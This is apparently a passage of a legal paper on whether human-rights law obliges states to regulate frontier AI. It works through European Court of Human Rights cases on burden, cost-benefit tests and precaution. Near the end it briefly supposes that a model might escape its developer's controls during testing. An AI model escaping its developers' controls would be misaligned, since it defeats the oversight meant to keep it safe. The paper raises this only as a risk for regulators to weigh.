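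Developers' own publications are closer to that kind of evidence. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, it said that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The filing went to a federal agency, so the US government had the statement. That agency's job is to protect investors, and a court would have to decide whether its knowledge counts as the knowledge of officials responsible for public safety. *Öneryıldız* helps the claimant, because the Court looked at what Turkish authorities at several levels knew.

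Official assessments of models can also go out of date quickly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles in a matter of months. This trend concerns ability, not danger, and it may not continue. Still, a government that relied in December on tests from January would be judging older systems than those in use, and METR's work would have given it reason to test again.

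## Which costs count and when they are too high

A state that foresaw a danger and had the power to act can still argue that acting would have imposed a disproportionate burden. The European Court of Human Rights has never defined "disproportionate". Judges have to decide whose costs to count before they can say that the costs are too high, and in a case about frontier AI that choice could determine the outcome.

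### Costs to the authorities and costs to everyone else

Demands on a state's staff, money and attention clearly count as costs. An inspector who spends a month at a data centre cannot spend that month at a chemical plant, and a parliament can pass only a limited number of laws in a year. *Osman* refers to a burden "on the authorities" and to their priorities and resources. Paragraph 21 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 also concerns burdens on states.

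The authorities may bear only the smaller share of the costs of restricting AI. A government that halted large training runs would have to pay inspectors and lawyers, but developers would lose profits, other businesses would go without better tools, and patients might wait longer for new drugs. A claimant can argue from the wording that none of these wider losses is a burden on the authorities. The reasons given in *Osman* support this reading, because the difficulty of policing and the choice between priorities are problems for public officials. The judges in *Öneryıldız* also asked whether a gas-extraction system would have diverted the state's own resources. If the claimant is right, the burden limit offers little protection to a government that refuses to impose a restriction that is cheap to administer, however much it would cost industry.

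Some private losses also cost the state money. If an industry loses €10 billion in profit and the tax rate is 25%, the state loses €2.5 billion in tax revenue, and more if it compensates the companies. The claimant could concede this and still argue that the other three-quarters of the loss should be left out of the comparison.

The government's best reply is that private losses still count as part of the general interest of the community. The Court has long held that the whole Convention requires a fair balance between that interest and individual rights, and the community includes people who would lose jobs, property or medical treatment. Munaretto reports that Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German constitutional court, called this kind of balancing an "inverse proportionality test". Judges normally use proportionality to ask whether a state has interfered too much with someone's rights.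 In the inverse test, they ask whether anyone can reasonably expect the state to protect a person, given the basic rights of others. The German court has since said that it reserves the proportionality test for cases of interference, so Grimm's phrase describes the problem better than it describes that court's practice.

The wording of the duty is compatible with the government's reply. *Osman* requires only measures that, "judged reasonably", might have avoided the risk. General Comment 36 calls for measures that are "reasonable" and do not impose disproportionate burdens on states. The Committee would have had little reason to include both conditions if "reasonable" meant only that officials could manage the work.

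The government probably wins this argument, but winning helps it less than it seems, because lost profits do not limit what the duty can demand in the way that a lack of police officers does. Lost profits have to be weighed against the lives at risk, and judges may give little weight to profits that a company makes by exposing other people to danger. A court could not dismiss delays to medical research as a commercial complaint, because someone who dies waiting for a treatment also had a right to life. Those patients cannot be identified in advance, but the same is true of the victims of an AI catastrophe.

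### Night flights and a steelworks

The European Court of Human Rights weighed an industry's profits against people's sleep in *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003). The applicants lived near Heathrow airport, where the government had introduced a scheme for night flights in 1993. The scheme gave each type of aircraft a noise score and each airline a quota, so an airline could fly a few noisy planes or a larger number of quieter ones. The applicants said the planes kept waking them, and they relied on Article 8, the right to private life and the home.

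Airlines had told the government that a single daily night flight typically brought in between £70 million and £175 million a year, with a profit of up to £15 million. Most of these flights were long-haul and landed before six in the morning. The government argued that if they had to land later, passengers would miss their connections and London would become a less attractive place to do business. The applicants answered that Berlin, Zürich, Munich, Hamburg and Tokyo all closed their airports to passenger flights for seven or eight hours a night.

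A chamber of the Court had ruled for the residents in 2001. It criticised the government for never critically assessing how much night flights contributed to the economy, either itself or through independent research. It also wanted a complete study beforehand to find the solution least onerous for human rights. The government appealed to the Grand Chamber, which reversed the ruling by twelve votes to five (Mondaq, *Aircraft noise and human rights*).

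The Grand Chamber thought it reasonable to assume that night flights helped the economy "at least to a certain extent", although nobody had worked out what it would cost to eliminate particular flights. It said that a government deciding such complex questions must carry out appropriate studies, but does not need comprehensive data on every aspect. A state that pleads economic harm therefore has to show that it studied the harm, but does not have to prove an exact figure.

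*Hatton* also answers much of the question of whose burden counts. The judges thought it hardly possible to separate the airlines' interests from those of the British economy. They also said that broadly the same principles apply whether the state is accused of causing the harm or of failing to regulate a private company. An AI developer's losses could count in the same way, as part of a national interest.

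Several facts made the case easier for Britain than an AI case would be. A sleep study had found that only 2% to 3% of people were especially sensitive to the noise. The applicants did not dispute that house prices had held up, so the judges thought that those who suffered most could move without losing money. Nobody could move away from a worldwide catastrophe. Britain had also restricted night flights at Heathrow since 1962 and reviewed the rules at least every five years. A government with no restrictions on frontier AI could not cite a similar record.

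Two years later, in *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a state that had a large industry to protect. The applicant lived beside a steelworks in Cherepovets, north of Moscow. Four of her neighbours were the applicants in a later case, *Ledyayeva, Dobrokhotova, Zolotareva and Romashina v. Russia* (2006). According to that judgment, factories and other fixed sources in Cherepovets released 349,000 tonnes of pollution into the air in 2003, compared with 97,000 in Moscow, which had about thirty times as many people. The authorities had drawn a buffer zone around the plant where nobody was supposed to live, but thousands of people did. In 1992 the town cut the zone's width from five kilometres to one. One of the neighbours sued for a new home and was put on a waiting list, where she was number 7,613 in 2004.

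In *Fadeyeva*, the Court accepted that the steelworks supported the regional economy and that this was a legitimate aim. It also thought it would go too far to say that Russia owed the applicant free housing. It still ruled against Russia because, according to the summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the state had neither offered her effective help to move away nor designed effective measures to bring the pollution down to acceptable levels. The Court awarded her €6,000. Prilutskaya, a Russian law lecturer, notes that some Russian newspapers wrongly reported that the judgment had solved the applicant's housing problem.

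Domestic law partly explains why *Hatton* and *Fadeyeva* were decided differently. The Grand Chamber observed in *Hatton* that the states that lost earlier environmental cases had broken their own rules, whereas the Heathrow scheme was lawful. In *Fadeyeva*, air pollution near the applicant's home in Cherepovets constantly exceeded the safe limits in Russian legislation. A state that has set a safety standard has already judged that the protection is worth paying for, so it will struggle to persuade a court that compliance costs too much.

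*Fadeyeva* also shows the limits of an economic defence. The steel plant's economic value justified keeping it open, but the state still had to reduce the pollution or help the people most exposed to it move away.

### Economic benefit and the right to life

Judges cannot simply apply *Hatton* to Article 2, because Article 2 lacks the economic well-being clause that let Britain rely on the economy under Article 8. A claimant can argue that the drafters allowed economic interests to limit Article 8 rights but chose not to allow this for the right to life. The Court also gives states less room for choice when the right is more important, and the right to life is more important than the interest in undisturbed sleep at issue in *Hatton*.

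Taken to its conclusion, though, this argument would require states to ban driving. Every government allows driving, knowing that some people will die, because the rest of the population wants to travel. Governments also allow construction and fishing despite the deaths they cause. The Court asks states to reduce the risk of a dangerous activity to a reasonable minimum, and judging what is reasonable requires some idea of the activity's benefits. Economic benefit must therefore count for something under Article 2.

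The most convincing way to reconcile the two positions is to treat the benefits of an activity as a reason to let it continue, but a much weaker reason to leave out a safeguard. The pleasure and profit of driving justify having roads, but not selling cars without brakes. On this view, a government could cite the potential medical and economic benefits of AI as a reason not to stop all training. It could hardly use them to justify never having required a safety test, unless the test would destroy most of the benefit.

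Who receives the benefit should matter too. Most people who accept the dangers of traffic also use the roads. If a model endangers people in a country that gains little from it, the claim that everyone is better off on balance is harder to justify to them. *Hatton* gives little guidance on this, because the Court was weighing the interests of London residents against their own country's economic interests.

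None of this settles the hardest case, in which no safeguard works and the state can protect people only by ending the activity. A court would then have to weigh the likelihood and number of deaths against the whole value of the industry, which the European Court of Human Rights has not had to do under Article 2.

### How British judges have approached the amount

British courts apply Article 2 through the Human Rights Act 1998 and have said more than the Strasbourg court about how cost enters the test. The leading statement comes from a 2007 decision on witness anonymity by the House of Lords, then the highest British court. The case arose from the death of Robert Hamill, a Catholic man, after an affray in Portadown, Northern Ireland, in 1997. His family said that the attack was sectarian and that police officers in a nearby Land Rover had done nothing to stop it. When a public inquiry called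 police officers to give evidence, some asked for anonymity because they feared for their lives. The inquiry refused almost all of them, and the House of Lords upheld its approach.

Lord Carswell divided the *Osman* test into two stages, according to New Law Journal's case report *In re Officer L* (2007). First, the risk must be real and immediate, a high threshold that stays the same whatever act the authorities are considering. Second, a judge considers proportionality when deciding how strict the precautions had to be. The standard at this stage is reasonableness, which depends on the circumstances, how easy or difficult it would be to take precautions, and the resources available. The College of Policing, which trains and advises police in England and Wales, tells officers that the law does not require them to avert a risk "regardless of all other considerations".

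This division largely prevents a court from counting the same burden twice. If the threshold is constant, a judge cannot call a danger unreal because the remedy is expensive. But British judges have not kept the stages entirely separate. The House of Lords case *Chief Constable of the Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle* concerned a prosecution witness whom the accused man murdered before the trial. One judge said it was hardly surprising that the whole test was stringent, given the choices about priorities and resources that *Osman* mentions.

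Lord Carswell treated the ease of a precaution as a separate consideration from resources. A precaution that costs little can still be difficult. Giving a witness anonymity costs almost no money, but in the Hamill inquiry it would have meant a less open investigation into a death that officers had allegedly failed to prevent. AI regulation creates similar difficulties. Requiring developers to hand over their test results is cheap, but officials then have to guard trade secrets and information that might help someone build a weapon.

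In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis (Appellant) v DSD and another (Respondents)* (2018), the judges of the UK Supreme Court disagreed about another kind of burden, that of having a court examine what the police did. The case concerned John Worboys, a London taxi driver who drugged and sexually assaulted women passengers between 2003 and 2008. Two of them sued the police for failing to investigate properly, relying on Article 3, which prohibits inhuman treatment and, like Article 2, creates positive obligations. All five judges found for the women, but for different reasons.

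Lord Hughes thought the duty should cover only structural failings, defects in the law or in the way the police organise their work. UKSC Blog's *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD & Anor* explains that he considered it undesirable for judges to review individual criminal investigations in detail. Police who expect a lawsuit over every decision may spend their time protecting themselves. He could still find for the women because the Worboys case involved structural failings.

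Lord Kerr, supported by the majority, held that serious mistakes in a single investigation could also breach the duty. The Cambridge University Law Society's *Police liable for significant operational failures in investigation* sets out Lord Neuberger's practical reasons for agreeing. He said that a duty to investigate means little unless the investigation has to be effective, and that it is often hard to tell whether a mistake was structural or operational. If a detective fails to check a suspect's record, for example, the cause may be carelessness or a lack of training. Lord Mance cared more about whether a failing was serious than about its type.

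This disagreement would pose little risk to a claimant who complains that a state has no rules for frontier AI, because all sides would treat a missing law as a structural failing. It would matter once a regulator existed and had mishandled an inspection. Under the majority's approach, the state would be responsible for a serious error but not for every minor one, which limits the burden of litigation.

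The Covid-19 pandemic produced a case closer in scale to the dangers people fear from AI. About 20,000 care home residents in England died of the disease in the first wave, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *R (Gardner) v Secretary of State for Health* (2023). In March 2020 the government had told hospitals to discharge patients quickly to free beds, and many went to care homes without a test. Two women whose fathers had died challenged the policy in the High Court. The judges held it irrational because it did not advise care homes to keep new arrivals without symptoms apart from other residents for fourteen days, so far as practicable, unless they had tested negative.

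The women won that point under ordinary English administrative law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court finds government's Covid policy in care homes unlawful* explains that they also relied on Article 2, under both the framework duty, which English judges call the "systems duty", and the operational duty. The court dismissed the Article 2 claim. It found no Strasbourg authority for an operational duty to protect a group as broad as the elderly residents of every care home from a pandemic, and it did not want to go further than Strasbourg had.

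*Gardner* is a problem for anyone relying on Article 2 against a danger that threatens a whole population. The human rights claim failed even though the judges knew how many people had died and the missing precaution was a few lines of advice. They rejected the claim because of the size of the group and did not hold that giving the advice would have been too burdensome. They also called its omission irrational, which suggests that burden would have been a poor defence if the duty had applied. The High Court's ruling does not bind Strasbourg, which has accepted in the cases on released prisoners that a state may owe protection to the public at large.

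### Three ways to measure disproportion

Under Lord Carswell's approach, a judge decides whether officials acted reasonably overall, considering the danger, what they knew, how hard the precaution was and what else needed doing. The judge can consider anything relevant, including matters that can't be expressed in money. But two careful judges can reach opposite results without either making an identifiable mistake, so officials have trouble predicting what the law requires.

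Cost-benefit analysis gives a more definite answer. An economist estimates how many deaths a measure would prevent, puts a monetary value on each and compares the total with the cost. The value usually comes from studies of what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk, and is not meant to measure what a particular person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay €30 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay €3 million to prevent one expected death.

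The third method, gross disproportion, comes from the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when an unsupported side of an underground road fell on him. The law required mine owners to make roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. The judges replied that only some roads needed support. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by proving that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

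The methods can give different results. Suppose an industrial plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. A €5 million safeguard would reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000 for 20 years, saving an expected 0.9 lives (0.0009 × 50 × 20). At €3 million per life, the benefit is €2.7 million. The safeguard costs more than this, so it fails a cost-benefit test. Under a gross-disproportion test with a factor of 3, the owner must spend up to three times the benefit, or €8.1 million, and so has to install it.

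| Method | What the judge asks | The €5 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness in the round | Was it reasonable to expect this step, given the danger, the state of knowledge, the difficulty and the available resources? | No fixed answer |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Is the benefit at least as large as the cost? | Fails, because €2.7 million is less than €5 million |
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 3 | Is the cost more than three times the benefit? | Required, because €5 million is less than €8.1 million |

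The European Court of Human Rights weighs all the circumstances together rather than calculating in this way. It has not set a monetary value on a life or a factor by which costs may exceed benefits. The example is still useful because it shows choices that judges also make, often without mentioning them.

The result depends partly on the value assigned to a life. The safeguard would pass the cost-benefit test at any value above about €5.6 million. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure more than twice that, so one government could reject a precaution that another would consider well worth its cost. The factor is just as open to argument. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive cites factors between 2 and 10, with higher ones for greater risks, but the courts have never fixed one.

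The choice of alternative can matter even more. Suppose a €1 million alarm would cut the annual chance of the accident to 1 in 2,000. It would save 0.5 expected lives, worth €1.5 million, and so would pass a cost-benefit test. The full safeguard would then cost an extra €4 million and save only another 0.4 expected lives, worth €1.2 million. The extra cost is more than three times the extra benefit, so the owner can refuse the safeguard under the same rule that required it before anyone thought of the alarm. Claimants in Strasbourg have done well when they could name a small precaution that the state had neglected, and the example suggests that this approach is sound, because the first euros spent on safety often save the most lives.

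Losses other than deaths can also change the result. If the accident would cause €500 million of damage, the safeguard avoids an expected €9 million of it over the 20 years, and so pays for itself even without counting the lives saved. Judges then don't need a common scale for lives and money, because the safer course is also cheaper. Munaretto argues that courts can readily intervene in cases like this, because a state that refuses to act is not saving resources. He cites *Plyler v. Doe*, in which the US Supreme Court said that any savings from refusing to educate the children of illegal migrants were insubstantial compared with the costs to the children and the country.

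Hindsight distorts all three methods. Even without the safeguard, there is about a 98% chance that the accident would not happen during the 20 years, so the €5 million would most likely benefit nobody. But a court usually hears the case after the accident, when the safeguard looks as if it would have saved 50 people for €100,000 each. A judge who follows the rule against hindsight has to assess the officials' decision using the odds they faced before the accident.

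There are good reasons to hesitate before extending the gross disproportion test from mines to states, even though it is attractive to claimants. The Coal Board ran the mine, earned money from it and sent the miner underground, whereas the police in *Osman* had not created the danger, and every hour they spent protecting one family was an hour not spent protecting someone else. If a court gave extra weight to whichever danger was before it, it might divert money from protecting people who were in greater danger but had not sued.

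The method suits a dangerous industry better, because the company that creates the risk can pay for the precaution out of its earnings and the state only has to write and enforce the rule. A legislature could require AI developers to take every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk, much as British law requires of employers. Judges would then review a company's spending under a domestic statute, and the burden on the authorities would be the cost of supervision.

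### Who has to prove that the cost is too high

When there is little evidence, the outcome may depend on who has to produce it. In *Edwards*, the employer had to prove that the precaution cost too much. In the Strasbourg cases on public budgets, Munaretto finds that the judges presume the government's choice was reasonable, and the applicant has to show that it plainly was not. In the disaster cases, the applicants had to identify a precaution, but the state had to give some reason for rejecting it.

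Some lawyers would go further and make developers prove that their products are safe. Druzin and colleagues consider this logical for AI, because developers should understand the threat before they put a product on the market. They borrow the reasoning of Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who argued in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests that the party causing a danger often holds most of the information about it. But they accept that this approach does not yet have enough international support. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

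A more modest rule, which would fit the existing cases, is that a government claiming a safeguard would ruin an industry would have to produce the estimate it relied on when it made the decision. In *Hatton*, Britain had inquiries, consultations and a sleep study to show the judges. An estimate from developers could be part of the evidence, as the airlines' figures were, though a sensible judge would take into account that the developers have an interest in the outcome.

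### Precaution and catastrophic risks

The calculations above work only if the probability of harm is known. For many dangers it is not, and international environmental law has developed the precautionary principle for such cases. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States are to apply this approach according to their capabilities, so Principle 15 makes some allowance for burdens.

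A measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one achieves the same protection. If two safeguards would each reduce the chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000, and one costs €5 million and the other €3 million, a cost-effective policy uses the second. A cost-benefit analysis would also compare the €3 million with the value of the protection. Druzin and colleagues rely on this difference to argue that states cannot use cost-benefit analysis as an excuse for leaving AI unregulated. They cite the European Commission, which said in 2000 that the proportionality of a precaution "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis", and an EU court, which has held that health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests.

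The European Court of Human Rights also cited the Rio version of the principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide. It did so in support of its finding that Romania had breached Article 8 by failing to seriously assess the risks or tell the public about them. Assessing risks and informing the public are among the least expensive things a state can do, so *Tătar* does not show that the Court would demand an expensive precaution against an uncertain danger.

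Opponents of AI regulation think that precaution gives too little weight to the benefits of AI. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that these benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that AI threatens human existence. On this view, regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin add that precaution would limit innovation and slow economic growth. Lost benefits should count, since a policy that considers only a technology's dangers will always favour a ban. But waiting is reasonable only if there would be warning of the danger and time to recover from it, and with AI there might be neither.

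The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that strong versions of it are incoherent because precautions create risks of their own, which the principle would also forbid. But he made an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for these risks, under which regulators would keep a large margin of safety and require less proof that the harm is likely. They should still choose the least costly means of achieving their ends.

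Arithmetic shows why he treated these risks separately. If a hazard that could kill 100 million people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year, it causes 1,000 expected deaths annually. At €3 million per death prevented, a state could justify spending €3 billion a year to remove it. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the figure falls to €30 million. When experts cannot say which estimate is closer, a cost-benefit analysis only converts a guess into euros. A gross-disproportion factor does not help much, because a factor of 3 or even 10 is small compared with a hundredfold uncertainty about the risk.

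Sunstein's exception helps a claimant who wants governments to act on AI before the evidence is complete, but it gives less support to any particular restriction. Because he requires the least costly means, a court would ask whether testing, security rules or a licence could provide the same margin of safety as a halt. Supporters of a halt would answer that these measures could not, and that a cheap measure which fails to prevent a catastrophe is not cost-effective. This reply is sound if they can show that the cheaper measures would fail. They would also have to answer his objection that precautions create their own risks, for example if a halt delayed a vaccine or left the most capable systems in the hands of a less careful state.

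## What the state must do even when the costliest measure is not required

If a court accepts that one measure would be a disproportionate burden, the government is excused only from that measure. The danger remains, and the government still has a duty to protect people from it. Lawyers can overlook this because the burden limit tends to come up in disputes about a single large step, such as clearing a slum or halting an industry, and the case can seem to be over once a court decides that step is not required.

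A state may choose its own means of protecting life, but it must still act. If it leaves out one measure, it must be able to name another that it took. Russia lost *Budayeva*, the mudslide case, after taking no measures.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights collected the principles from its earlier environmental cases. They include duties to regulate dangerous activities, study their effects and inform the public. The Court repeated the burden limit in the same passage, so these duties exist alongside it.

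Read together with the disaster cases, the passage yields a checklist. A court is likely to ask whether the state:

- assessed the risk;
- informed the public;
- considered cheaper alternatives;
- regulated the activity;
- enforced its rules;
- acted in time;
- gave reasons for what it declined to do.

Most of this costs little compared with a ban. Enforcement can be expensive, and there the authorities may still rely on their limited resources.

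### Switzerland's missing carbon budget

*KlimaSeniorinnen* shows how a state can fail the checklist even when it has a wide choice of policies. A 2011 Swiss law required greenhouse gas emissions to fall 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. The government's own 2009 assessment had found that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25% to 40%. Between 2013 and 2020, Swiss emissions averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level.

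Parliament passed a stronger law, which voters narrowly rejected in June 2021. A stopgap set targets up to 2024. A new Climate Act, which voters approved in 2023, set targets from 2031 onwards and aimed at net zero by 2050. No law covered the years from 2025 to 2030, and the Act left the government to propose concrete measures "in good time".

The Court gave states a reduced margin of appreciation on whether to commit to fighting climate change and set adequate targets, and a wide margin on how to reach those targets in light of their priorities and resources. Switzerland said that voters in the referendum had rejected the proposed means and not the goal. The Court agreed that the means were for the Swiss to choose, but the state was still responsible for the gap that the vote had left in the law.

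The Court gave several reasons for narrowing states' discretion over targets, among them the gravity of the threat, the general consensus about the stakes and the commitments that states had already accepted. A claimant in an AI case could rely on the gravity of the threat but would struggle with the other two, because experts disagree about the worst dangers and governments have not agreed on a common limit. A court might still ask whether the government had set any aim, such as a level of risk it would not accept.

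The most damaging gap was the lack of a national carbon budget. Switzerland replied that no established method existed for calculating one country's share, and that its existing policy took a similar approach to a budget. The association estimated that Switzerland could emit another 440 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, given equal shares per person worldwide and a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Even with its planned cuts, Switzerland would use that up by about 2034.

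The Court was not convinced that a state could regulate climate change effectively without a national carbon budget or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions. It approved the reasoning of the German constitutional court, which had rejected the argument that a national budget was impossible to determine. It did not order Switzerland to adopt the association's figure and would have accepted an equivalent method. The Court therefore did not accept impossibility as a reason for failing to quantify emissions, though it left the choice of actual cuts largely to the state.

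States must also set intermediate targets, provide evidence that they are meeting them, keep the targets up to date and act in good time. The Court said it would assess these points as a whole, so a single shortcoming would not necessarily amount to a breach. It ruled against Switzerland, which had several shortcomings.

### Delay as a burden

In one passage of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court treated burden as a reason against delay, saying that states must act immediately and set intermediate targets "to avoid a disproportionate burden on future generations".

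To see why, suppose a country may emit another 440 million tonnes and currently emits 40 million a year. If it starts now and cuts by the same amount each year, it has 22 years to reach zero and must cut about 1.8 million tonnes annually. If it waits five years, it uses up 200 million tonnes and has 12 years left, so it must cut about 3.3 million tonnes annually. The people who govern and pay taxes later must then make cuts nearly twice as large each year because their predecessors waited.

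This does not turn the burden limit into a right of future generations, because the Court did not say that it was extending the limit beyond burdens on the authorities. *KlimaSeniorinnen* is also not a direct precedent on the right to life, because the Court found a violation of Article 8. The judges thought it "more questionable" whether the Swiss failures were life-threatening enough for Article 2 to apply. But they said that the principles under the two articles are very largely similar, so the judgment is useful in right-to-life cases.

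Delay could also make AI restrictions more burdensome. If hospitals and businesses come to depend on a system, withdrawing it later will hurt more people than refusing to license it would have. A government that used the time to learn could reasonably reply that AI has no fixed budget that shrinks each year, and that waiting may bring better knowledge and cheaper safeguards. It would be harder for a government that did nothing to object to a burden that its own delay had increased.

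### Illegal waste in Campania

Since at least the late 1980s, organised criminals, businesses and individuals have dumped, buried and burned waste, much of it hazardous, on mostly private land near Naples and Caserta in southern Italy. Italians call the area Terra dei Fuochi, or "land of fires". About 2.9 million people live in the municipalities the authorities listed as affected.

In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, held that Italy had violated the right to life. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a note from a set of English barristers, describes this as the Court's first finding of an Article 2 violation in an environmental pollution case. (The deaths at the Istanbul tip came from an explosion.)

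Italy had known about the dumping for decades. A parliamentary commission reported illegal dumps and rising cancer rates in 1996. The next year, an informer from a criminal group told Parliament about the systematic burial of hazardous waste, and the state kept this evidence secret until 2013. Studies published in 2004 and 2005 found more cancer in areas with illegal dumps. In 2011 the US Navy issued precautions to its personnel living there, although it had little information from the Italian authorities.

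For Article 2 to apply, the Court said, even an inherently dangerous activity must create a "real and imminent" risk to life, meaning a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close in place and time. The applicants met this condition because they had lived for a long time in places that officials themselves had identified as polluted. They did not also have to link a specific substance to a specific disease, even though the government argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness.

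Scientific uncertainty about the precise effects on each applicant could not cancel the duty. The general risk had been known for years, and investigating it was one of the most important parts of the duty. If uncertainty could cancel the duty, the Court reasoned, a state could use its own failure to investigate as proof that it had never had to act.

This reasoning helps a claimant in an AI case whose government has asked developers no questions. The imminence condition is less helpful, because many of the feared AI dangers depend on systems that do not yet exist, whereas dioxins and heavy metals were already in Campania's soil, air and water. The Covenant's initial requirement, a reasonably foreseeable threat, would be easier for such a claimant to meet.

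The Court accepted that the pollution was exceptionally complex, with many sources and kinds of contamination, and that this gave the Italian authorities more latitude over practical measures. But it also held that such a serious threat required a "systematic, coordinated, and comprehensive response". The size of a danger can therefore excuse a state from solving it quickly, but it can also increase how much the state must organise.

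The judges went through Italy's record item by item:

- **Assessment.** A 2013 decree began the systematic testing of farmland. It did not cover air pollution or other land, and in 2021 testing of some plots had not begun.
- **Clean-up.** A 2019 report on the whole region found that work had finished at about 3% of the sites that needed it. At about 70%, no procedure had started.
- **Health.** Officials did nothing to carry out the health provisions of a 2014 law until June 2016.
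- **Enforcement.** The government cited seven sets of criminal proceedings. The Court accepted four as evidence of effective prosecution, which was too few.
- **Information.** Several health studies were public, but a danger this large called for a strategy to tell residents about the risks and about what the state was doing.

The Court found that the Italian government had not shown the diligence that the situation demanded. It reached this finding without asking how much a full clean-up would cost or whether Italy could afford one. In several places it criticised the government for failing to explain a delay or to say whether a programme had finished. Missing paperwork counted against the state because the state should have had it.

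One reason for the result in *Gardner*, the English care homes case, was the lack of Strasbourg authority for protecting so broad a group. *Cannavacciuolo* weakens that reason, because the Strasbourg court required protective steps for residents across an area with nearly three million inhabitants. But the court tied the duty to known pollution in listed places and did not call it an operational duty.

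Because thousands of other applicants were waiting with similar complaints, the Court indicated general measures. Within two years of the judgment becoming final, Italy must draw up a comprehensive strategy with deadlines and identified resources, create an independent body to monitor it, and put all relevant information on a single public platform. The Court called decontamination urgent but did not say how many sites Italy must clean, so Italy chooses the order and method of the work.

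### Assessment before approval in Norway

Italy was responding to an existing danger. The duty to assess applies earlier, when a state is deciding whether to allow something new. In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six young people complained that Norway had not properly studied the effects on the climate.

In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided in October 2025 and again under Article 8, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state must carry out an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment before authorising a potentially dangerous activity. The state must do this in good faith, using the best available science. For petroleum production, the assessment must estimate the greenhouse gases the project would cause, including those from burning the fuel abroad. Officials must check whether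 the project is compatible with the state's legal duties on climate change. They must also consult an informed public while all options are still open.

Norway had fallen short when it granted the licences, because officials had put off studying the climate effects and the Norwegian Supreme Court had allowed them to assess emissions from exported fuel later. The European Court of Human Rights still unanimously found no violation, because a company that finds oil needs a separate approval before it may extract any. An exploration licence gives the company no legitimate expectation of getting that approval. The authorities could still refuse it, and opponents could challenge an approval in court.

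There was evidence that this safeguard had failed before. Norwegian law lets officials waive the later assessment, and they had apparently approved several projects without studying the emissions from burning the fuel. The Court said that widespread waivers could completely undermine the purpose of an assessment, but it gave more weight to recent developments. The Norwegian Supreme Court had said that the constitution obliges officials to refuse a project if climate considerations require it, another European court had ruled that national courts must remedy a missing assessment, and the government had promised to assess future projects fully.

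Heri and Jamali (2025) note in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that the European Court of Human Rights also rejected claims about discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights. The judgment became final on 28 January 2026.

A government might apply this reasoning to AI by treating training as exploration and public release as extraction, so that a full assessment could wait until a developer wanted to release its model. The comparison works only if the earlier stage is fairly safe. Exploration does not burn the oil, but a model can cause harm before release if thieves steal it or if it escapes its developer's controls during testing. An assessment just before release would come too late to prevent those harms.

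### Protection or paperwork

A state could study a danger, publish the study, hold a consultation and then change nothing. Two scholars have questioned how much the climate judgments require beyond this.

Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*, argues that the Court left Switzerland's duties too abstract to guide what states do. Positive obligations rest on the idea that people would have been better protected if the state had acted. The Court discussed this causal question at length, but did not return to it or to the burden limit when deciding whether Switzerland had complied. She objects that mixing procedural failures with substantive ones let the Court avoid saying how a particular omission had increased the risk. Her criticism concerns the Court's reasoning and does not deny the importance of climate change.

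Her criticism of how the court handled the burden limit is hard to answer. *KlimaSeniorinnen* gives no indication of how deep a cut in emissions would have been disproportionate, so neither side in an AI case can use it to show whether a particular restriction would be a disproportionate burden. Her point about causation is weaker when applied to Switzerland's lack of a carbon budget, because without a figure for total emissions, nobody could tell whether any set of measures was enough.

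In *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*, Reich describes the judgment as creating a right to due process in climate policy. The Court ruled against Switzerland by sixteen votes to one but said it could not be "detailed or prescriptive" about the remedy. It left the remedy to Switzerland, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments.

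Reich's account of Swiss politics suggests why a court might prefer to leave the choice of measure to the state. Swiss judges must in principle apply federal statutes even when these conflict with the constitution, and voters reject about 42% of the bills that opponents take to an optional referendum. An international order to impose a particular fuel tax would have clashed with that system, whereas an order to set a target and show how to meet it lets voters choose between a tax, a subsidy and a ban.

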